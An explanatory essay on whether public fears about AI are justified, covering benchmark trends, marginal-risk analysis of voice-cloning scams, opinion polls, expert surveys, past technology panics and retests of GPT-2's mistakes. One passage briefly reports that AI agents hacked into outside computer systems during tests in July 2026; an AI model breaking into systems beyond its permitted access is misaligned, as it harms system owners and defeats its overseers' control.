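# Are Public Fears About AI Justified? What Early Failures and Later Evidence Show

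## What people fear from AI, and what would justify a fear

Public fears about artificial intelligence (AI) range from job losses, fraud and faked pictures to weapons, hacking and human extinction. By late 2026 such fears were common, and so was irritation with them. In a September poll of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Boston 25 News). Two weeks earlier, Albergotti (2026), technology editor of the news site Semafor, had warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe predictions of death by AI will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval. Clear Thinker's newsletter essay *America Is Scared of AI. China Isn't* goes further and treats American worry as a loss of nerve. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Jesse Singal expressed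 some sympathy for anyone trying to follow the debate, and pointed out that some smart people take the gravest warnings seriously while others call them hysterical nonsense.

Some of this is a real dispute about evidence. A good deal of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

### The basic terms

Most of the fears concern generative AI, which means systems trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. The trained program inside a generative AI product is called a model. ChatGPT is a product, for example, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a model. An AI agent is a model that has been given tools and a goal and takes many steps with little human input. Many programmers already use agents. Singal describes people who have stopped writing code and now supervise agents, some of which start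 other agents for parts of the job.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Capability means what a model can do when someone uses it well. It doesn't include what the model usually does when people use it carelessly, or the harm that results.

### How fast measured capability has risen

ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of how well AI systems cope with the unfamiliar, launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and then plan a route to the end. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of them. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, according to ARC Prize's own launch paper. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored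 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

That figure comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model, which sets the tools it can reach and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for every company's model, so the scores can be compared fairly. With memory features that OpenAI had designed for it, Astra scored 99.9%. On the Standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, so anyone who had tried only the low setting would have thought poorly of it.

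People often dismiss fears about AI because current systems visibly fail. A wrong sum or a malformed hand in a picture is good evidence of what a model did on one occasion, but weaker evidence of what that model can do, and weaker still of what its successor will do.

A single benchmark can mislead, especially once the best models score too close to the top to be distinguished. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model needs scores on at least four of more than three dozen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's 2025 impact report. The scale has no natural zero. Epoch fixed one model at 130 and another at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, as the data site Globaia notes.

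| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The record gained about 4 points in the fifteen months after GPT-4 and 24 in the fifteen months after GPT-5. Growth sped up when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without the feature. The last two values in the table come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, published around the time Epoch changed its scoring method. That change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about a point on average.

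Epoch's trend line, extended to mid-November, gives 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, and Claude Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched Claude Fable 5.2, according to Zvi in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter. Two models in one month are still weak evidence that progress has sped up again, but the older trend is steep enough for most purposes here.

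Neither series measures harm, though, and people disagree about how much a general score shows. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will keep improving. The index supports Alexander on the trend, but a benchmark score has little bearing on Pinker's point about observation and experiment, which concerns what a clever system would still have to find out before it could do anything in the world.

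### Three meanings of "justified"

Someone who calls a fear justified may mean that the feared event is likely, that the worry is reasonable given current evidence, or that the benefits of acting on the worry outweigh the drawbacks.

In everyday life, precautions are often sensible even when the harm never happens. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast is a false alarm, a warning about a harm that turns out not to exist or to be negligible, but the person who got out of bed to check still behaved sensibly. Fire insurance is worth buying even though most houses never burn down. A harm can also be nearly certain while every available remedy is worse than the harm itself.

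In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk interviewed the AI entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan, who called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people fear mostly because of science fiction. Kaplan would not rule it out, but he put its likelihood in the same class as that of an alien landing. Albergotti's complaint is more about priorities, since attention given to one danger is not available for another. The 64% who told pollsters that AI was developing too fast were not predicting any particular disaster, so they could be right about the pace even if Kaplan is right about extinction.

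A fear can be reasonable even when the harm is unlikely, but a frightening scenario alone does not justify a precaution. How much proof to require before acting depends on how severe and permanent the harm would be. This question is most pressing for biological weapons.

### Five tests for a fear

To compare fears as different as unemployment and faked video, it helps to put the same questions to each:

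1. Capability: can AI systems do the thing now, or will they be able to soon?
2. Path to harm: who would do it, and what else would they need?
3. Added risk: how much does AI add to what people could already do without it?
4. Size and reversibility: how large and how likely is the harm, and can anyone undo it?
5. Observed evidence: what has happened so far?

A critic who lists a chatbot's blunders is challenging a fear only on the first test. A person can concede that test and stay unworried, as Kaplan does. He has argued at times, as Mounk put it to him, that something like human-level general AI may already exist, and his doubts concern the later tests.

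The last test is the easiest to misread. A harm may go unrecorded because it does not happen, because nobody is counting, or because the systems it would require are only months old. A vivid case shows that a harm can happen, but not how often. The five tests also leave out the downsides of precautions, so a fear that does well on all of them may still not justify a particular law or ban.

### Working out the added risk

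Researchers usually call added risk "marginal risk". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest method for estimating it. The six-step method addresses the misuse of models that anyone can download and run, but it also works for other AI tools once the analyst states what they are being compared with.

For emails that pretend to come from a colleague, the analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, since a lone criminal and a state agency work differently. The next two steps describe the world without the new models: how much of this fraud people already commit, and how well existing defences such as spam filters and criminal law limit it. The analyst looks for evidence that the models add anything only at the fourth step. A filter that catches a fraudulent email may catch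 it whether a person or a model wrote it, in which case more fluent prose adds little. The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders can adapt, perhaps with AI of their own. Finally, the analyst writes down the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or get cheaper.

Researchers often leave out some of these steps. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of AI misuse against all six and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They noted that this did not make the studies wrong, but it meant that the studies could not show an increase in risk on their own. When they applied the steps to two cases themselves, they rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. They rated the added risk from sexual images altered without consent as considerable, because a person with no expertise could use a model that someone else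 had already adapted to depict a particular victim.

Both ratings date from February 2024, when the best model scored about 126 on Epoch's index. A low rating from that time should be redone before anyone relies on it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

The choice of baseline can also hide a harm. If evaluators compare each new model only with the one before it, each step may look small while the total harm grows. The third test therefore uses what people could do without AI as its baseline. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method also cannot weigh a model's benefits against its risks or deal with dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

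### An example: a cloned voice on the telephone

A fraudster can feed recordings of a person's speech to a program that then produces new sentences in that voice. The result is a deepfake, a realistic image, video or sound recording of a real person made or altered with AI. A father might answer the phone, hear what sounds like his daughter in tears, and send money.

General capability indices don't show how well AI can clone a voice, because they test skills that cloning doesn't require, such as playing unfamiliar games. A cloned voice used in a scam only has to convince one frightened listener over the phone for a minute or two. Ovadya and Whittlestone had already described such financial scams in a 2019 paper, one of the seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined. The paper also discussed the safeguards that two companies, Lyrebird and Synthesia, had put in place.

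Ovadya and Whittlestone counted people with no expertise in machine learning among those who might use voice cloning to cause harm. But besides a cloned voice, a fraudster needs a recording of the right person, a relative's phone number, a believable emergency and a way to collect money before anyone checks. Each of these requirements gives a bank, a telephone company or the family a chance to stop the fraud.

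Added risk is harder to establish. Impostors can phone people with invented emergencies without AI, so the added harm is the money that a scammer gets with a cloned voice and would not have got without one. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the 2019 paper had set out the threat and its own assumptions clearly, but had only partly addressed the four steps in between. It contained little about how much damage such scams were doing or how well the safeguards worked, and almost no direct comparison with other technologies that fraudsters could use just as well. A better test would use the same script on two groups of volunteers, with a cloned voice for one and a human mimic for the other, and count how many in each group agree to pay.

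A scam call can take no more than the victim is able to send, and a bank may be able to stop or recover the payment if it is told in time, so this fraud is far from an irreversible harm. The danger comes from the number of calls, if software makes each one cheap.

Observed evidence needs more care than it usually gets. A father who receives a scam call may be certain he heard his daughter, but that does not prove the voice was machine-made, because a good mimic on a bad line could also convince him. A case is much stronger if investigators have the recording or the software. Official loss figures help only where the authorities count voice-cloning calls separately from other impostor calls, and even then they leave out victims who never report.

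The worry is therefore reasonable, and some precautions are plainly worth taking. Hanging up and calling the daughter back on her own number takes a minute, and works as well against a human mimic as against a voice clone. Knowing how likely a given family is to receive such a call would require a proper count of cases.

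## How public worry about AI forms, and where experts see it differently

Americans' opinion of AI has become more negative since 2021, though how much depends on the pollster and how the question is asked. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, regularly asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. By June 2026, 52% were (Pew Research Center, 2026), and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

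Among people aged 30 and over, most of that rise came in the first two years. Younger adults kept getting more worried, and in June, for the first time, a majority of them (55%) were more concerned than excited. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next two decades has also risen, from 61% in 2024 to 73% now.

Other pollsters' figures show a different trend. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. The figure was 40% in 2023, so opinion has mostly returned to where it was. Quinnipiac University asks about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm than good was 44% in Quinnipiac University (2025), 55% in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March, and 53% in a second poll with the same title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*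 (2026), released on 30 September.

| Pollster | Answer counted | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In spring 2025, Pew surveyed people in 25 countries and found that the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%. The share was about half in the United States and Italy, and 16% in South Korea. People in all three countries can use much the same chatbots, so the technology alone can't explain how worried they are.

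AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. This widely reported result doesn't show that fear of AI has grown, because Chapman had never asked specifically about AI before, according to the Greek news site Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Some of the differences between ranks are also tiny. Of the 1,221 adults surveyed, 51.9% feared what AI might do to politics and 51.8% feared that someone they love would fall seriously ill.

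### How the wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac makes people choose between more harm and more good, unless they decline to answer. Gallup also lets them say that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% choose that option. As a result, Gallup finds fewer people on either side, with 39% seeing more harm (53% in Quinnipiac) and 9% seeing more good (34% in Quinnipiac). Gallup also asks about society, while Quinnipiac asks about daily life. A newspaper could truthfully cite Quinnipiac to report that most Americans expect AI to do more harm than good, or Gallup to report that most don't.

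Results also differ when pollsters ask about concern and excitement separately. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both. The 80% is compatible with Pew's 52%, because Pew counts only people who are more concerned than excited.

People can also give both hopeful and gloomy answers in the same survey. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. Yet more people expected harmful unintended outcomes (69.5%) than valuable ones (51.7%). These answers are compatible, because someone can expect AI to improve life for the average person and still expect it to cause some unintended harm.

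People are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs overall than to worry about losing their own. In March, 70% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% a year before. Only 30% of people with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, so the 70% figure doesn't measure personal worry. Both answers could be right if the losses fall on a minority, or on people who haven't started work yet.

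### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change minds?

In July 2026, news broke that AI agents had hacked into outside computer systems during tests. If frightening news drives opinion, polls should show a jump in public worry about AI between spring and autumn.

Answers to the broad questions show no sign of a rise in worry. Quinnipiac's figure for more harm than good went from 55% in March to 53% in September, a change well within the margin of error. In late September, 64% said AI was developing too fast, close to the 63% who said so in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Another 16% in the Pew survey were unsure, while almost nobody was undecided in September. If Pew's unsure respondents had split the way the others did, the February figure would have been about 75%. An Economist poll by YouGov (2026) found 71% in early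 May.

These comparisons are limited because pollsters use different panels and wording, and a broad question about pace may miss a change in what people worry about. Quinnipiac's September poll found 73% concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% of them "very". The March release has no figure on survival, so these two polls can't show whether that fear grew over the summer.

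The clearest increase, Quinnipiac's 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026, came before the break-ins, and Pew finished its June survey two weeks before the best-known attack. The incidents may have given people a new reason for a view they already held.

### Dread, control and unfamiliarity

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job. He could picture a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the I-35 motorway day and night. Another of his fears came from the film *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", Boston 25 News reported.

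*Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article by the psychologist Paul Slovic, offers an explanation for such fears. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, and found that two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the differences. Dread is highest for hazards that people feel they can't control, that could kill many at once, or that burden some people while others benefit. Unfamiliarity is highest for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict government regulation of it. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths per year much more closely.

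AI seems to fit the control part of dread well. In a Pew survey of more than 3,400 adults, covered in CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, more than half were open to AI analysing medical scans and lab tests if a health professional supervised it, but 41% didn't want AI to make a diagnosis on its own. When Quinnipiac asked people in March to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading scans, 81% still wanted both the tool and a human, and 3% wanted AI alone. Worries about accuracy can't fully explain that answer, because the question stipulated that the tool was better, though some people may have thought two readings were safer than one.

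Some evidence suggests that unequal benefits add to dread. In April 2025, 60% of Americans in households with incomes above $200,000 told Quinnipiac that AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives. In households below $50,000, 59% expected more harm than good. Richer people may be more likely to own shares in AI companies or have jobs in which AI helps them. But they also differ in education and in how much they use AI tools, and the poll doesn't separate these causes.

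Unfamiliarity works less well. If AI frightened people mainly because they didn't understand it, those who knew least should worry most. The March poll shows the reverse:

| How much people say they know about AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat excited |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 44% |
| A good amount | 39% | 44% |
| Just some | 35% | 37% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 12% |

People who say they know more about AI are more often very worried and also more often excited, while those who say they know hardly anything are mostly unenthusiastic. Only about 200 of the 1,397 respondents claimed to know a great deal, but the 19-point gap in strong concern is larger than chance would normally produce. Respondents rated their own knowledge, so someone who has watched many alarming videos may sincerely claim to know a great deal. Slovic's dimension also covers whether scientists understand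 a hazard, and well-informed people may be the most aware of how much scientists still don't know about AI.

### News, arguments and other people

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this habit can feed on itself. As people repeat a fear, examples become easier to recall, which makes the fear seem more plausible. Some people join in because they assume that so many others must know something, while others keep their doubts quiet to avoid looking callous or foolish. Campaigners and journalists can start the process deliberately, and politicians may then act on a danger that nobody has measured.

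A proper test on AI would track news coverage and public opinion together, ideally by interviewing the same people repeatedly. The summer of 2026 was a crude version of that test, and broad measures of public worry didn't rise. This counts against the simplest explanation, that each alarming headline frightens more people. It doesn't rule out a slower cascade over several years, which would look much like the rise in Pew's surveys.

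Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied how people respond to hearing the case for alarm directly. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies went largely unimpeded.

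The researchers could match the answers of 89 people. On average, their estimates rose by 6 percentage points. Most didn't change their answer, but 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The effect was strongest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them, which increased the group's average by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs.

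A single evening can shift newcomers' views, at least for an hour. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up, and people who had just listened to Soares, who co-wrote the study, may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Before he spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey. The audience was so far from typical that its estimates are not a reliable guide to what the public thinks, let alone to how likely extinction is.

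### Does using AI make people less worried?

People who use AI tend to worry about it less. In the Chapman survey, 46% of those who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. Marketplace's correspondent wasn't sure whether familiarity with AI makes people trust it or whether people who like technology are already optimists, and the survey can't show which is true.

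The trend over time suggests that familiarity with AI does little to reduce worry about it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, according to Quinnipiac University. Over the same period, the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points. Young adults report the most familiarity with AI, yet their views of it have worsened faster than anyone else's. If using a chatbot reliably reduced worry, national worry should have fallen as the tools spread. Something else might have raised worry faster than use lowered it, but the simpler explanation is that people who were already keen on AI started using it first.

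Using AI and knowing about it may also affect people's views differently. An earlier study of ChatGPT by Lee and colleagues found that people who knew more about it saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. That would explain how the Chapman and Quinnipiac results can both be right.

### Trust in companies and government

People who can't inspect an AI system have to rely on those who build and regulate it, and most Americans trust neither group. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. About four in ten adults trust neither Democrats nor Republicans on the issue.

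Between 2025 and 2026, Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, while the share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Gallup surveyed different people each year, so these results can't show which change came first. A young graduate who can't find work might blame AI and then stop trusting the companies that sell it. Or young people might distrust the companies first, and so expect their new products to do harm.

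Low trust can be a sensible reason for worry even when someone knows little about the technology. Few airline passengers understand jet engines, but they fly because they trust that someone competent has checked the plane. Most Americans want checks on AI too. Quinnipiac found in September that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

### Which failures people notice

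In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 Americans about an invented chatbot called Waso. The researchers wrote 24 short scenarios, many adapted from real incidents. In one, the owner of a dog with diarrhoea asks for advice, and Waso recommends putting the dog down and lists clinics that will do it. Each participant saw one scenario, either in full or with only what the user wanted from Waso, in which case they had to say what could go wrong.

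They mostly thought of bad answers. Of the responses to that question, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned made-up information. People rarely brought up malicious use, or companies collecting and using data in objectionable ways, although both are common in published reports of AI incidents. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice what they can see for themselves in a chatbot's reply.

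That makes visible mistakes a poor guide to the whole range of risks. A user who catches a chatbot inventing a fact learns about its reliability, but not about what a criminal could do with the model. The experience could also make the user complacent, if the criminal's uses depend on capabilities that the user never tries.

Yet people rank misuse high when pollsters name it. In September, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking in a poll of 2,051 adults. Apparently many people recognise the danger of misuse when it is mentioned but don't think of it unprompted. A pollster's list of dangers can therefore make a fear look more prominent than it is in everyday life.

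Li and colleagues' design may have exaggerated the gap. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves doing harm. The sample was also unusually experienced, with 85% having used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey the researchers cite. Many participants liked the tools, and more than half of the participants' comments on what generative AI can do were entirely positive.

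### Where experts and the public differ

Pew Research Center surveyed the US public and AI experts separately in 2024, asking many of the same questions, and published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. "Highly concerned" here means extremely or very concerned.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
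| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |

People who understand AI still worry about some of its risks. The experts were as worried as the public about bias, and slightly more worried about inaccurate information. Both groups were also more afraid that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. The two groups differed most over jobs, human connection and personal benefit.

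AI researchers have limited expertise on those subjects. Pew's experts, who had all published on AI, know how models work and probably have a better sense than most people of what the next ones will do, which matters for the first of the five tests. But labour economists are better placed to judge whether employers will then sack people and whether those people will find other work, and psychologists are better placed to judge whether chatbots will weaken friendships. The AI experts' views deserve the most deference on whether AI gives false information, and the public already agrees with them about that.

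Experts' answers may also reflect their own circumstances. Someone who builds AI for a living can expect a good salary from it, so the 76% who expect to benefit personally may be right about themselves. Where they work seems to matter too. Pew found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. It also found that 53% of male experts were more excited than concerned, but only 30% of female experts were. If Pew had surveyed more university researchers or more women, it would have found more worry among experts.

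Loakman and Lin (2026) raise the question of self-interest in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, which compares 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. They found that 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public favoured letting companies train models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. They point out that easier access to data can help practitioners' careers, while many other workers fear being replaced by the resulting products. They also criticise Pew for surveying only Americans who belong to a questionnaire panel. Their own sample has bigger problems, though, because they recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people swap survey responses, so their percentages can't be generalised to Europeans as a whole.

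### What 272 experts said about catastrophe

A different panel of experts sounds far more alarmed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds and covered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, panellists divided probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

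If governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%.

In these estimates, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage, so an expert could give a high estimate without expecting anything close to mass death. Adding up the 18 risks also doesn't show that catastrophe is almost certain, because the panel never estimated the chance of at least one occurring, and a single event, such as a cyberattack, might count under several headings.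 Saeri and colleagues present the figures as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies.

The panel also disagreed about what to worry about most. When each member picked three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if the picks had been random.

Slovic's experts could look up how many people a hazard killed each year. Nobody has such figures for most AI risks, so the Delphi panel had to use judgement, as the public does. The panellists had thought about the subject for longer and had to give reasons to their peers, which makes their answers more informative than a poll of the public. But people who agree to answer three rounds of questions about AI risk probably take it more seriously than the average engineer.

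The Delphi results also weaken the idea that experts as a whole dismiss the public's fear about jobs. Even with safeguards, the panel gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. A year earlier, Pew had asked experts how concerned they felt, and most weren't very concerned. A person could consistently give both answers, since an 11% chance of disaster means it probably won't happen.

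### People have panicked about technology before

Many people who dismiss AI fears point to earlier fears about new technology. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a 1941 paper in which the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Later generations had similar worries about television, video games and social media.

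Orben argues that the same cycle keeps repeating. A new technology spreads, parents and commentators worry about its effect on the young, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no shared theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start almost from scratch and spend years arguing over weak data. By the time they can offer useful advice, the public has moved on to a newer technology.

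The history is a good reason not to treat alarm alone as evidence of danger. Parents are frightened of chatbots, but parents were once frightened of radio serials too. But critics of AI fears often go further and argue that because people always panic about new technology, this must be another panic.

That argument relies on a skewed sample, because people call an alarm a panic only after it has turned out to be wrong. In the 1920s, public-health scientists warned that leaded petrol would poison people, and they were right, but hardly anyone includes their warning in a history of technology panics. To find out how often alarms are false, a historian would have to list every serious warning about a new technology, including the ones that came true. Orben's cases are also mostly about what entertainment does to children, so they are a fair comparison for worries about chatbots and teenagers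 but a poor one for worries about hacking.

Even a good count of past alarms would give only a starting estimate. If 18 of 20 had come to nothing, a new alarm would have a one-in-ten chance of being right before anyone looked at the evidence. That might be too low to justify studying whether radio dramas corrupt children, but it would be high enough to justify a serious investigation of something that could kill thousands of people. Orben complains that the research arrives too late, which is a reason to start it earlier.

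How a belief spreads doesn't show whether it is true. An availability cascade can spread accurate warnings as well as false ones. A person who first worried about AI because of *The Terminator* may still be right that companies should test their systems.

Current public opinion doesn't look much like panic. People's broad worries barely changed during a summer of alarming news, and they distinguish between AI that schedules a doctor's appointment and AI that makes the diagnosis. According to CBS News, very few Americans want to stop AI completely, and most think the country needs it to stay competitive. When Quinnipiac University offered four options for what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, the most popular option, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

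## Early failures that were soon fixed: GPT-2's mistakes and a bet on AI images

Critics pointed to the visible failures of computers long before chatbots. In the late 1950s, the researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that the ten years were nearly over and that no program could play even decent amateur chess; a ten-year-old had beaten one of them.

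In 1967, Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Thirty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus complained that people had misread him. He had described the programs of 1965, he said, and had never claimed that computers couldn't play chess. He was right about those programs, and Simon and Newell's prediction was off by about thirty years. But anyone who took his report as a sign that computers would stay bad at chess was proved wrong within two years.

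Some people also misjudged what a computer would need to win at chess. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that in 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. Deep Blue later beat a grandmaster, but it couldn't even play draughts.

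### GPT-2's mistakes

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which listed mistakes by GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text a user typed. When a prompt added one trophy to two on a table, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. In its completions, a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English, and one from the Greek island of Mykonos spoke fluent Creole.

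Marcus acknowledged that GPT-2 wrote fluently, kept to a topic and coped well with typing errors. It also correctly said that a person from Athens speaks Greek and one from Rome speaks Italian. It went wrong mostly with smaller places, which its training text presumably mentioned less often. Marcus thought this pattern showed that GPT-2 had learned which words tend to follow which, but didn't understand what it was writing about. It got about 20.6% right on his own pilot benchmark.

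An old idea in philosophy, often linked to John Locke, holds that experience is enough to produce intelligence and that a mind needs hardly any inborn structure. OpenAI had given GPT-2 text from 8 million websites and almost no built-in knowledge, so Marcus treated it as a test of this idea. He concluded that the idea had failed and wrote that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

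That conclusion makes one claim about GPT-2 and another about its successors. The trophy and cookie examples strongly support the first. For the second, Marcus argued separately that predicting the next word isn't the same as working out what has happened in a story, so a model trained only to predict would keep failing however much text it was given. OpenAI's next models tested that prediction.

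### Retesting the same prompts

In *My Bet* (June 2022), Alexander gave nine of the failed prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. The model counted three trophies and four cookies correctly and gave the right languages for the people from Mykonos and Hamburg. It also said that drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle would probably be fatal, whereas GPT-2 had said the drinker would get sick of it. Alexander counted between five and seven right answers, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried a similar question alongside each prompt to check whether OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's exact wording, and found no sign that it had.

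Some of the remaining mistakes disappeared when Alexander changed the wording. GPT-3 had written that someone from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish. This was a fair guess, because the model produced likely continuations of a text and Americans rarely tell one another that they speak fluent English. When Alexander made it clear that he wanted the person's most likely first language, the model gave English, so the first wording had understated what it could do.

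By then, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published a second list of mistakes, this time by the original GPT-3. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) described a model that wrote well but understood little. In one example, someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 writes that the drinker is dead. Alexander tried six of these failed prompts on the newer version and gave it 4.5 out of six. He gave half a mark on the example in which a lawyer goes to court in a bathing suit.

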